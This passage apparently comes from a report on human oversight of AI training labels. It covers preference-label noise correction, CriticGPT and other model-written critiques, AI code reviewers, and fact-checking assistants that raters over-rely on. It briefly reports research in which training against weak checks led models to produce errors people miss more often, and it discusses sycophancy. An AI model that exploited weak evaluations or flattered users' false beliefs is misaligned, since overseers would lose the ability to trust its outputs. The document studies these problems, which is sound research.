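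The programming result is less affected. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the programming experiment, but they would be somewhat surprised if these issues explained most of the effect. The experiment's main weakness is that its reward used no human labels. It shows what happens when a model trains against two easy tests, which are a crude version of the checks that hurried people tend to make.

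The study therefore shows that people miss more errors after a model has trained on rewards that can't detect them. It can't show how large the effect is in a company's ordinary training, because the time limits were short and the models were small by current standards. The effect could be stronger or weaker with larger models, since they are right more often but their remaining mistakes may be harder to find.

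### Correcting for random errors

Some training methods tolerate wrong labels. One of the simplest, label smoothing, treats each label as, say, 90% certain instead of 100%, so that the model doesn't learn extreme rewards to fit mistaken labels. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that this improved a reward model. Reversing the labels in the 20% of pairs that ranked lowest on the paper's measure of preference strength also helped, which suggests that many of those labels were wrong.

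If the share of wrong labels is known, training can subtract their effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for one such method, robust DPO. DPO has a loss, a number that training tries to make small, which is low when the model favours the response that the rater chose. Robust DPO replaces it with

`[(1 − ε) × loss with the label as given − ε × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε)`

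On average this gives the loss that the correct labels would have given. It amounts to solving the earlier formula for P:

`P = (recorded preference − ε) / (1 − 2ε)`

With ε at 0.25, the method corrects a recorded preference of 0.70 back to 0.90. At 0.50, it fails because it would have to divide by zero, and labels that are wrong half the time contain no information.

The correction backfires if the errors aren't random. In the invented case with a catch rate of 0.30, the correct answer wins 44% of comparisons. If a company believes that a quarter of its labels are wrong at random and applies the formula, that figure falls to 38%. The company has treated the raters' lean towards the wrong answer as a real preference weakened by noise, so the correction strengthens it.

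### Finding the wrong labels

Newer methods try to identify individual wrong labels by comparing them with the model's own predictions. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) starts with ordinary DPO, then uses how closely each label matches the model's predictions to estimate whether the label is right, reversed or a tie. It trains the model towards the opposite preference when a label is probably reversed, and towards no preference when the pair is probably a tie. Over 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, this method beat ordinary DPO in 60.5% of comparisons on average, against 55.5% for the next-best method, but with the smallest model its win rate on one benchmark was 42.5%.

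Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each label a weight w between 0 and 1 and calculate its probability as

`w × P(label is the true preference) + (1 − w) × P(opposite is the true preference)`

Training uses a label as given when its weight is 1, ignores it at 0.5 and reverses it at 0. Labels that match the model's own ranking of the responses, or conflict with it only mildly, keep a weight of 1. In a test with a language model, the win rate didn't fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%. It was higher than the win rate of ordinary DPO trained on the labels before flipping, perhaps because some of those were wrong too.

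Luo and colleagues also proved a limit on how accurate any such method can be when each pair has only one label. Suppose flipped and unflipped labels are equally common, and careful raters prefer response B 90% of the time. Someone who knew this would still misclassify 10% of the labels, because a label for response A may be an unflipped label from the one careful rater in ten who prefers A. If careful raters preferred response B only 60% of the time, that person would misclassify 40%. Wrong labels on close pairs are therefore the hardest to find, and in Wu's experiment they also did the most damage.

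The other limit is more serious for missed errors. Luo and colleagues' proof that their method works requires the first round of training to point in the right direction. The labels can't show that it does, because reversing every label and every weight would fit the data equally well. With a catch rate of 0.30 in the invented case, the first round favours the assertive wrong answer. The labels that contradict it favour the correct answer, and most come from raters who caught the error. Any label the method discounts or reverses on these pairs is therefore correct. Dawid and Skene's method goes wrong in the same way when most raters miss a bug.

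Xu and colleagues' method allows errors to depend on the pair of responses. It estimates the chance that a label is wrong from features such as the responses' length, and alternates between training this estimate and training the language model. With 40% of the UltraFeedback labels flipped, its accuracy was 71%, compared with 52% for DPO. The test favoured the method, though, because the researchers chose which labels to flip with the same type of formula that the method uses to estimate errors. They made the test somewhat harder by giving the method only the length-based features.

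The method can learn that raters make more mistakes on long responses but not that they favour long responses, because its features include the size of the difference in length and omit which response is longer. A rater who favours long responses will mislabel a pair when the shorter response is better and label it correctly when the longer one is, but the method has to assign the same chance of error to both cases.

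Training methods that tolerate wrong labels can also hurt performance when few labels are wrong. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), a family of these methods did slightly worse than the baseline at the lower of two noise levels and better at the higher one. A company would need some estimate of its raters' error rate to know whether such a method is likely to help.

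The company can correct a systematic error if it knows the error's direction. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that a penalty of the right size is the smallest change that stops training from making the model more sycophantic. But a person or another system has to recognise the agreement and know that the belief is false. A penalty on assertive wrong answers would likewise require finding the wrong answers first. In the invented case, the labels themselves would penalise these answers if help, such as a model-written critique, raised the catch rate above 37.5%.

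## Help from model-written critiques

Model-written critiques help people find more flaws, but there is little evidence that they help people pick the better response. OpenAI tested this directly in two projects, published in 2022 and 2024, and the critiques made no clear difference in either.

### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model at OpenAI to criticise summaries that each covered one aspect of a text. The model learned by imitating critiques that OpenAI's raters had written. In one example, the summary was supposed to describe the setting of a story about a quiet king called Steve. It placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting is a video game.

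In the main experiment, raters read a summary of a text about 2,000 to 3,800 tokens long and listed every flaw they could think of, with no time limit. Assisted raters also saw eight critiques from the model, minus any duplicates, starting with those it scored as most helpful. They could copy a critique into their list with one click and edit it there. The model wrote some of the summaries, and a rater doing the task honestly wrote others. The rest were misleading summaries, in which the same rater had planted a flaw that was hard to detect.

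Assisted raters listed about 50% more flaws than unassisted raters. Most of the flaws they listed came from the model's critiques, and they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used.

| | Unaided | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Model's summaries in which raters found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of the model's summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws that raters found | 27% | 45% |
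| Share of raters' critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The planted flaws are the best evidence because the researchers knew what raters should find. Critiques raised the catch rate by two thirds, but assisted raters still missed more than half of these flaws.

For the last two rows, the people who wrote the misleading summaries judged whether each critique of them was valid. Assistance hardly changed the share of valid critiques, but assisted raters listed more flaws, so they also made more invalid critiques. If unaided raters' 0.62 valid critiques per summary were 73% of their total, they made about 0.23 invalid ones. The same calculation gives 0.39 for assisted raters.

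With critiques, raters found more flaws at every level of severity, but the largest increase was in minor ones, and most of the extra flaws were things the summary left out. In a random sample of the model's critiques, all five about one summary of a speech by Mike Pompeo concerned the spelling of "principals". Three gave the correct spelling, "principles", and raters marked each of these as helpful. The other two got the spelling wrong.

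In an earlier trial, raters found more flaws when they saw more critiques: 0.74 per summary with none, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight. They took about six minutes in each case. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) cautions that summaries like these are not difficult to evaluate. On a harder task, critiques might help more because people miss more, or they might help less if the model also misses more.

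The model could also detect flawed summaries more reliably than it could explain the flaws, and this gap did not shrink in larger models. A rater who sees only the critiques doesn't benefit from everything the model can detect.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues built CriticGPT, a critic for Python code based on GPT-4. Instead of only imitating people's critiques, it learned from people's judgements of its own. The training was RLHF with critiques in place of ordinary responses:

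1. A contractor inserts a bug into a ChatGPT answer and describes it, as explained earlier.
2. The same contractor compares four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one made from the contractor's own description. The contractor rates each from 1 to 7 on questions such as whether it mentions the inserted bug, misses another serious problem, raises a false alarm or contains a nitpick (a complaint too small to matter). The contractor also ranks the four overall.
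3. A reward model learns to predict the overall rankings, and the critic trains against it in the usual way.

Contractors tended to rate their own critiques more highly than independent raters did, though they occasionally found a model's critique more helpful or more complete.

Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automatic evaluations than those trained on code with inserted bugs. The researchers suspected that without a known bug to look for, contractors disagreed too often about which critique was better, so the reward model learned less from their comparisons. Without training on inserted bugs, ChatGPT would have needed, by a rough extrapolation, about 30 times as much pretraining compute to miss as few of them as CriticGPT did. CriticGPT may be weaker on kinds of mistakes that contractors seldom thought to insert, as explained in the section on estimating rater error.

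### Trading completeness against false alarms

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to mention any particular bug, but also more likely to contain a false alarm. CriticGPT's review of the `/safedir` program from an earlier section correctly pointed out that a similarly named directory would pass the check. But it also raised a false alarm by suggesting that opening files only for reading could create vulnerabilities, although the user had not asked for any other kind of access.

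McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off with a search that runs each time the critic reviews a program. In the first round, the software makes the critic begin by quoting a passage of the code, so that it has to find something to comment on. The critic writes four critiques this way, the reward model scores them, and the software keeps the best two. In the next round, the software makes the critic quote another passage at the end of each of these two critiques and continue in four different ways, which gives eight new candidates. Again the best two go forward. After four rounds there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidates, and the software picks the one with the highest value of

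`reward score + bonus × number of quoted passages`

The bonus determines how long the chosen critique will be. Suppose the best candidates with two, four and five quoted passages have these invented reward scores:

| Quoted passages | Reward score | Total with no bonus | Total with a bonus of 0.2 | Total with a bonus of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | **1.5** | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | **2.0** | 3.2 |
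| 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 | **3.3** |

With no bonus, the software picks the shortest critique. With a bonus of 0.2, it picks the critique with four quoted passages, and with a bonus of 0.5, it picks the one with five. The researchers tried four bonus sizes, which gave averages of two, three, four and five quoted passages, and used the size that averaged four for their main results.

A company can change the bonus without retraining the critic, but McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would produce the best training data. To find out, they would have had to collect separate labels and train a separate model for each setting, which was too expensive.

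### What assisted contractors wrote

To test CriticGPT as an assistant, the researchers gave contractors a review form already filled in with its comments. Contractors could keep, delete or edit these comments and add their own. They often kept or deleted comments, but less often edited them or added new ones.

Other contractors then compared the resulting critiques without knowing who or what had written them. The code in this test contained bugs that raters had found during ordinary labelling, and the contractors could see a description of the known bug.

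Raters preferred the assisted critique to an unaided one in 60.4% of comparisons. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure is probably between 56% and 65%. They also preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to unaided ones in 62.8% of comparisons, so there is no sign that having a person revise the critique made it more appealing overall.

Contractors assisted by CriticGPT wrote critiques with fewer false alarms and nitpicks than CriticGPT's own, and these critiques were about as complete. They were much more complete than critiques written without help, but contained more false alarms and nitpicks. As with the summaries, help led contractors to report more real problems and also more false ones.

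OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) opens by saying that people with help from CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". As the post explains later, this figure is how often a second person preferred the assisted critique, not a gain in accuracy. Nobody in this test chose between two responses, so it produced no preference labels.

The 60.4% can't easily be converted into a catch rate either. Suppose the person comparing two critiques always preferred one that caught the bug to one that missed it, and flipped a coin if both caught it or both missed it. Then

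`preference for assisted critiques = 0.5 + (assisted catch rate − unaided catch rate) / 2`

and 60.4% would mean that help raised the catch rate by about 21 percentage points. But contractors were also judging conciseness, accuracy and general usefulness. If they liked the assisted critiques partly for their style, the real increase was smaller, and if false alarms put them off, it was larger.

Even if raters caught the deciding bug 21 percentage points more often, the accuracy of their labels would rise by only about ten points, because raters who miss the bug can still guess right. False alarms about the better response could cancel some of that gain.

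### Rechecking "flawless" responses

The CriticGPT paper examined the "flawless" responses mentioned earlier, most of which were not about code. Contractors who could read CriticGPT's critiques substantially downgraded 24% of the responses it had flagged, while second raters without critiques downgraded 6% in a separate exercise.

The responses CriticGPT flagged probably had more problems to begin with, so critiques did not necessarily make people four times as likely to find a problem. How much this matters depends on the share of responses CriticGPT flagged, which the paper doesn't report. The table shows three possibilities, assuming the 6% figure holds for "flawless" responses in general.

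| Share of responses flagged | Most that unaided raters could have downgraded among the flagged ones | Downgraded with help, as a share of all responses |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24% | 6% |
| 50% | 12% | 12% |
| 75% | 8% | 18% |

The middle column is based on the assumption that CriticGPT flagged every response an unaided rater would have downgraded. If it flagged a quarter of the responses, unaided raters would also have downgraded 24% of the flagged ones, so selection could explain the whole gap. If it flagged three quarters, unaided raters could have downgraded at most 8% of them, so seeing the critique must have accounted for at least two thirds of the downgrades.

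Some of the downgrades may also have been mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges that its trainers sometimes mislabel a response after reading a critique that describes a problem that isn't there. An experiment could separate these effects by hiding the critique from half of the people who review flagged responses and having experts check every downgrade.

Even if selection explains the whole gap, the result is useful to a company that can recheck only some of its labels. Reviewers found a serious problem in about one in four flagged responses, compared with about one in 17 when they rechecked without a critic. McAleese and colleagues improved on this by starting with the responses whose critiques had the highest reward scores. Those responses were more likely to have a real problem, and their critiques contained fewer false alarms.

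### Whether critiques improve the label

Saunders and colleagues first tested critiques on comparisons, the task that produces preference labels. They took the combined judgement of five unaided raters as the correct answer and measured whether critiques helped a single rater match it. Critiques written by people improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount. The model's critiques made raters faster, but the gain in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers dropped the experiment because detecting an effect needed too much labelling, and switched to counting flaws.

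This test was somewhat unfair to critiques. If all five unaided raters missed a flaw, an assisted rater who caught it and changed their choice would count as wrong. Critiques could therefore improve a rater's score by correcting careless mistakes, but not by revealing an error that everyone else had overlooked. Human-written critiques helped despite the same disadvantage, so the model's critiques were probably not good enough.

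McAleese and colleagues avoided this problem by using the pairs of contest programs described earlier, in which one program passed the automatic tests and the other failed. Assisted contractors worked under the same conditions as unaided ones, except that they also saw a model's critique of each program. They were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers called the results "broadly negative".

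The researchers had a plausible explanation. They had to generate many programs for each problem to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, but they generated only one critique of each program. The critic therefore usually failed to find the subtle mistakes in solutions to problems that ChatGPT could solve only occasionally. It was also an early version, without the search. A critic that can solve the problems itself might do much better, and they expected this test to become more useful as critics improved.

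Neither project tested whether assisted labels lead to a better model. McAleese and colleagues wrote that the ideal experiment would be to train one model on labels from assisted contractors and another on labels from unaided ones, then compare the models' code. This was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. They added that it might not, because a critic can remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones.

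The invented case from the previous section shows how this could happen. In that case, training favoured the correct answer only if the catch rate was above 37.5%. Suppose the model makes two kinds of error, and unaided raters catch 40% of each. With a critic that is good at spotting the first kind, raters catch 80% of those errors, but because they follow the critic, they look less hard for the second kind and catch only 30% of them.

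| | Unaided catch rate | Correct answer wins | Assisted catch rate | Correct answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of error | 40% | 52% | 80% | 84% |
| Second kind of error | 40% | 52% | 30% | 44% |

If the two kinds of error are equally common, critiques raise the overall catch rate from 40% to 55%. But the reward model then scores answers with the second kind of error above correct ones, which it did not do without critiques. This is a realistic danger only if critiques draw raters' attention away from other errors.

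### Where critiques direct attention

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of model-written reviews on 29 people, all but one of them professional developers. The researchers took small programs, such as a stopwatch and a to-do list, and inserted problems ranging from duplicated code to bugs. Participants reviewed some programs from scratch and others starting from a ChatGPT review. For the rest, they started from a review that listed every inserted problem. The researchers had written this review themselves but presented it as automatically generated. Each condition had 24 reviews.

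Participants kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT raised, and their final reviews listed 11.8 issues on average, compared with 7.7 without help. But they reported a median of 50% of the inserted problems with or without help. Most of the other issues that ChatGPT raised were less serious. Two developers who were not in the experiment rated these other issues 1.6 on average on a severity scale from 1 to 3, compared with 2.2 for the inserted problems. ChatGPT also missed some severe bugs, including one that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16.

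On average, ChatGPT's reviews identified 42% of the inserted problems. If participants had kept all of these and found half of the rest, they would have reported about 71%. They fell far short of that, possibly because ChatGPT found mostly the problems that people would have found anyway, leaving the hard ones, or because participants stopped looking for problems that it hadn't mentioned.

The researchers favoured the second explanation, and the locations of the comments support it. Individual reviews covered about as many lines in both conditions, but participants who started with ChatGPT's reviews mostly looked in the same places as one another. Together they commented on 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 for unaided participants.

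The experiment was too small to show whether ChatGPT's reviews modestly helped or modestly hurt participants' ability to catch the inserted problems. Under the study's statistical model, if unaided participants reported 50% of the problems, the true rate with the reviews could be anywhere from about 33% to 66%. The reviews also came from GPT-4 with a simple prompt, not from a model trained as a critic.

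With the complete reviews, participants usually reported all of the inserted problems, which shows that people will pass on good critiques. But they also passed on nearly everything that ChatGPT wrote, so the result doesn't show that they can tell good critiques from bad ones.

The form of the help may matter too. Both Tufano and colleagues and McAleese and colleagues gave people a review that was already filled in, so anyone who did nothing accepted every comment. People seem less willing to use suggestions when that takes work. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, a randomised study from 2025, gave reviewers at a machine learning conference a model's suggestions for improving their reviews. Reviewers had to revise their review to use a suggestion, and only 23.6% of those who received suggestions used any. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a company could easily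 test both designs on its own raters.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people an automatic review only after they have submitted their own. This should preserve their independent search and still let them add what they missed. It would take longer, but participants spent about as long with ChatGPT's reviews as without them anyway. Even the complete reviews didn't save time, because participants still had to check every comment. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), which followed the introduction of a review tool in industry, also found no clear time saving. Changes took longer to complete than before, possibly because programmers were fixing the problems the tool reported.

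### Code reviewers in everyday use

When OpenAI announced CriticGPT in 2024, it said it was starting to bring similar models into its labelling pipeline. Its published follow-up is about programmers instead of raters. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe an AI reviewer that comments on pull requests, which are proposed code changes that other people check before accepting. They write that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". The new reviewer can read the whole codebase and run the code. In tests on an earlier model, these abilities helped the model find more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms.

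The team chose to let the reviewer miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. A comment is worth making if this comes out positive:

`chance it is right × cost it saves − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm`

Suppose that checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. If fixing the bug would save an hour, the comment is worth making when it has more than a 21% chance of being right. If the fix would save only ten minutes, the chance has to exceed 75%.

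Trębacz and colleagues recommend the opposite balance for automatic checks that score a model's code during training, where catching more mistakes matters more than avoiding false alarms. A rater's assistant falls somewhere in between, because its critiques affect training only through a person, who has to check each one and may believe a wrong one.

Several companies and research teams have published figures on how programmers respond to automatic comments, but they measure different things:

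| Source | Reviewer | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | OpenAI's, used within OpenAI | Comments after which the author changed the code | 52.7% |
| Anthropic | Claude Code's, used within Anthropic | Findings that engineers marked incorrect | Under 1% |
| Lin and colleagues | CodeRabbit | Comments accepted, among those with a reply | 36.4% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Copilot | Comment threads marked resolved | 72.9% |
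| Cynthia and colleagues | Cursor | Comment threads marked resolved | 67.2% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Codex | Comment threads marked resolved | 54.8% |

The most favourable figure comes from Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), which announced a tool that uses several agents to look for bugs and check one another's findings. After the company adopted it, the share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. In one case, the tool warned that a one-line change would break a service's login system, and the engineer said they wouldn't have caught it. Engineers marked under 1% of the tool's findings incorrect, but any findings they ignored would count in the tool's favour.

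Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, give a much less favourable picture of CodeRabbit, a popular commercial reviewer. They used a language model to classify developers' replies to 31,073 of its comments on public projects, up to September 2025. Developers rejected 56.3% of these comments. Some of the rejected comments were reasonable but clashed with the developer's plans or tastes. Others reported problems that didn't exist, and these false alarms made up about 24% of all comments with replies. The sample leaves out more than 90% of CodeRabbit's comments, because nobody replied to them. This may make the tool look worse than it is, since a developer might fix a real bug without replying but write a reply to explain why a comment is wrong. Acceptance rose by about half a percentage point a month over the two years.

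The higher figures for Copilot and Cursor come from *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), which covers 54,713 comments on Python projects. "Resolved" here means that someone closed the discussion, which a person can do without changing any code. Unresolved comments weren't necessarily wrong either. In the 470 open discussions that the researchers read, developers had accepted the comment in 114 and said it was incorrect in 67. The best predictor of whether people resolved a comment was whether it included replacement code they could apply directly, so these rates partly reflect convenience.

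*AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) separates three events that such figures can combine: applying a suggested edit, closing the discussion, and fixing the problem. Even a perfect count of fixes would measure only whether the comments were right, not what share of bugs the tools caught, because nobody knows how many they missed.

Comparisons suggest that human reviewers and models notice different problems. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT reviewed 179 pull requests and raised only 10% of the issues that human reviewers had. It also raised many issues that they hadn't, and about 40% of those were meaningful.

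OpenAI's figures also suggest that model-written code, which is what raters judge, is somewhat harder to review. Authors changed the code after 53% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written by people, but after 46% on those written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent. When Trębacz and colleagues gave the reviewer less computing time, the share of known problems it found fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code.

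Raters may be worse than these developers at rejecting false alarms, because they usually know less about the code. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, CodeRabbit warned of a critical bug that would make a program load new pages forever. The developer replied that the server determines whether there is another page, so the loop would stop. Someone who had seen only the code would have had little reason to doubt the warning.

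## Help from search results, evidence and verdicts

To check a model's criticism of a factual claim, a rater usually needs a source. In experiments at Google DeepMind, quotations from web pages made raters more accurate. The model's reasoning and verdicts did not, because they misled raters when the model was wrong. Once raters had more practice, the quotations no longer made a clear difference.

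### An assistant that checks facts

Jain and colleagues, whose unaided raters appeared earlier, trained Gemini 1.5 Pro to check facts by imitating fact-checks that people had written. Given one sentence from a chatbot's response, the assistant works in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web, and keeps searching until it has enough information to judge every claim.
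3. It selects the most relevant quotations, which must match the search results word for word.
4. It explains whether the quotations support each claim and gives a verdict on each.
5. It gives a verdict on the whole sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim in it is accurate.

In the paper's example, the assistant splits a statement about strawberries as a source of vitamin C into two claims, that strawberries contain the vitamin and that the amount is a significant part of what a person needs. One quotation gives an adult's daily requirement as 40 mg, and another gives the vitamin C in 100 g of strawberries as 58.8 mg. A rater who sees only these two numbers can reach the verdict without help.

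The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and discarded outputs with formatting errors, which left an average of about 33. They took the majority verdict as the model's answer and the share of outputs that agreed with it as the model's confidence. Since the verdict was always "accurate" or "inaccurate", confidence could range from 50% to 100%. This confidence was a fairly good guide to how often the model was right.

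### Sending doubtful sentences to people

The model judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, while the majority of unaided raters judged at most 84.7% correctly. Replacing all the model's verdicts with people's would have made the labels worse overall. But people did better than the model on sentences where its confidence was low. Jain and colleagues therefore kept the model's verdict when its confidence was above 62%, meaning that at least 21 of its 33 outputs agreed, and used people's verdict for the rest.

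This rule sent 280 sentences to people, about 15% of the total. The model was right on 60.5% of them and the unaided majority on 71.3%. On the other 1,638 sentences, the model must have been right about 92.4% of the time, so the combined accuracy was

`(1,638 × 92.4% + 280 × 71.3%) / 1,918 = 89.3%`

This is 1.6 percentage points better than the model alone. The figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result. The gain may also be smaller on other tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), routing on confidence beat the model alone by only 0.4 points on a mix of knowledge, reading and deception tasks.

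### Ten ways to present one fact-check

In the second round, Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group had no help, eight saw different parts of the assistant's output, and the last saw two complete outputs supporting opposite verdicts. The researchers warned the assisted groups, in the tutorial and on the screen, that the assistant could be wrong.

| What raters saw | Individual accuracy on the 280 sentences |
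|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% |
| Search queries and results | 68.7% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% |
| Two outputs with opposite verdicts | 64.9% |
| Five other combinations of reasoning, verdicts and confidence | Slightly above no help |

The caption of the paper's chart gives the unaided figure as 69.3%, but this appears to be a mistake. The appendix gives 67.3%, and the results for sentences that the model got right (71.3%) and wrong (61.5%) average out to almost the same number:

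`0.605 × 71.3% + 0.395 × 61.5% = 67.4%`

Evidence therefore raised accuracy by six points, not four.

Evidence was the only form of help that made a statistically significant difference. If it had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 2% of the time. But the researchers compared nine kinds of help with the unaided group. If none of the nine had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one difference this large, in either direction, would be nearly 20%. Evidence also did significantly better than opposing outputs and verdicts shown with confidence, but not significantly better than the other six displays. When the researchers repeated the comparison with a bonus for accurate raters, evidence was ahead by 72.4% to 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

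### When the model was right and when it was wrong

The overall averages combine large effects in opposite directions, so the next table separates the sentences the model judged correctly from those it judged incorrectly. The paper's text doesn't give the table's last figure, but it follows from the overall accuracy of 69.8%.

| What raters saw | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
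| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% |

Evidence helped by eight points where the model was right and did no harm where it was wrong. Reasoning and verdicts helped by about 15 points where the model was right, but hurt by about as much where it was wrong. Neither the warnings nor the bonus prevented this over-reliance. Raters also under-relied on the assistant, since those who saw its reasoning and verdicts still rejected about one correct verdict in seven.

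Whether a company should show verdicts therefore depends on how often they are right. If m is the share of sentences that the model judges correctly, and the rates in the table hold for other sentences, then

`accuracy with evidence = 79.3% × m + 64% × (1 − m)`

`accuracy with reasoning and verdicts = 86% × m + 45% × (1 − m)`

Showing people evidence and showing them the model's verdict work equally well when m, the share of sentences the model judges correctly, is about 74%. On the 280 doubtful sentences m was 60.5%, so evidence was the better choice. Showing people the verdict is the best option only when m is between about 74% and 76%, because above that range it is more accurate to use the verdict without people. The exact limits are uncertain, and people would presumably do better on easier sentences, but the calculation shows why a display that works well across all sentences may be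 a bad choice for those the model often misjudges.

### Combined systems and practised raters

To test evidence in the combined system, Jain and colleagues ran another round with 264 people, enough for a majority vote on each sentence. Individual raters who saw evidence were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences, and their majority was right on 84.5%. The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy when it used these votes instead of the unaided ones. It labelled about 38 more sentences correctly than it did with unaided votes, and about 69 more than the model alone.

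Some of that improvement probably came from experience. The unaided votes were from the first round, while the votes with evidence came later, from a pool of raters who had since had a chance to practise. The researchers acknowledge that this may have raised the later scores. In a third round, they made a fairer comparison by testing unaided and assisted raters over the same period.

| Who judged the doubtful sentences | Earlier rounds | Third round |
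|---|---|---|
| The model | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| Unaided people | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| People with evidence | 91.3% | 90.5% |
| People with evidence, reasoning and verdicts | Not reported | 89.3% |
| People with all of these and confidence | Not reported | 88.9% |

These figures are for the whole system, with a majority vote on the doubtful sentences. In the third round, evidence added only 0.2 points, or about four sentences out of 1,918. Individual unaided raters in that round were right on 74.1% of the doubtful sentences, slightly more than raters with evidence in the second round.

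Showing raters the full output, with verdicts and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Raters who saw reasoning and verdicts in the second round had scored 69.8%, so people with this kind of help hardly improved between the rounds, while unaided raters gained almost seven points. This may be because people kept deferring to the model, so their own skill made less difference. However, the second-round display left out confidence, so the two kinds of help weren't identical.

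People could join more than one group, so some of the unaided raters may have learned search techniques from the assistant. If so, evidence could help train new raters even if experienced ones don't need it. Jain and colleagues did not test this. They measured only whether labels on single sentences were accurate, not whether raters chose the better of two responses or whether a model trained on the labels improved.

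### Passages, explanations and both sides

Jain and colleagues' unaided raters could search the web, so the experiment tested how much it helped to have the search done for them. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) gave its unaided group only the claim, so its results show how much access to information helps.

The researchers recruited 80 people in five groups of 16. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia, aiming to make them hard to verify. Four of the groups received help. One saw the ten most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia. Another saw an explanation that ChatGPT had written from those paragraphs, which included its verdict. A third saw one explanation of why the claim was true and another of why it was false. The fourth saw both the paragraphs and the single explanation.

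| What people saw | ChatGPT's verdict was right | ChatGPT's verdict was wrong | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 59% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 73% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% | About 69% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | About 77% |

The columns refer to the verdict in ChatGPT's ordinary explanation, even for the groups that didn't see it. The last two totals are estimates based on that verdict being right 78% of the time.

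Passages and explanations were about equally helpful overall, but people took one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had only the claim. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have become suspicious. Those who rejected a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, one explanation rejected a claim about where Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried, then gave details that supported the claim.

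These results are consistent with Jain and colleagues', even though explanations with verdicts did as well as passages here. Both experiments show the same trade-off, but the models differed in reliability. By the same calculation as before, passages beat explanations only when ChatGPT is right less than about 70% of the time. It was right more often than that, while Jain and colleagues' model was right on only 60.5% of the doubtful sentences. In both experiments, explanations would have been a poor choice for the items that the model found hardest.

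Seeing explanations for and against a claim reduced over-reliance but also made correct explanations less useful. People usually chose the side that seemed more convincing, or noticed that both explanations reached the same conclusion. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. The supporting explanation repeated this ranking and attributed it to Wikipedia, while the opposing one correctly ranked him fifth. Readers could not tell from the explanations alone which rank was correct, and some chose wrongly.

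On the claims where ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw only its explanation were right 35% of the time. Adding passages raised this to 43%, but the difference could be due to chance, and people with passages alone scored 54%. The combination may still be the best overall, with an estimated accuracy of 77%. Si and colleagues found no significant advantage over passages alone, but groups of 16 are too small to rule one out.

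Passages can also fail, because the search may not find the right ones. The ten paragraphs contained all the sentences needed to verify a claim for only 81.5% of claims. When some were missing, people with passages did worse, and ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 67.6%. Explanations based on the same search therefore tend to fail on the same claims as passages.

### More errors caught without higher accuracy

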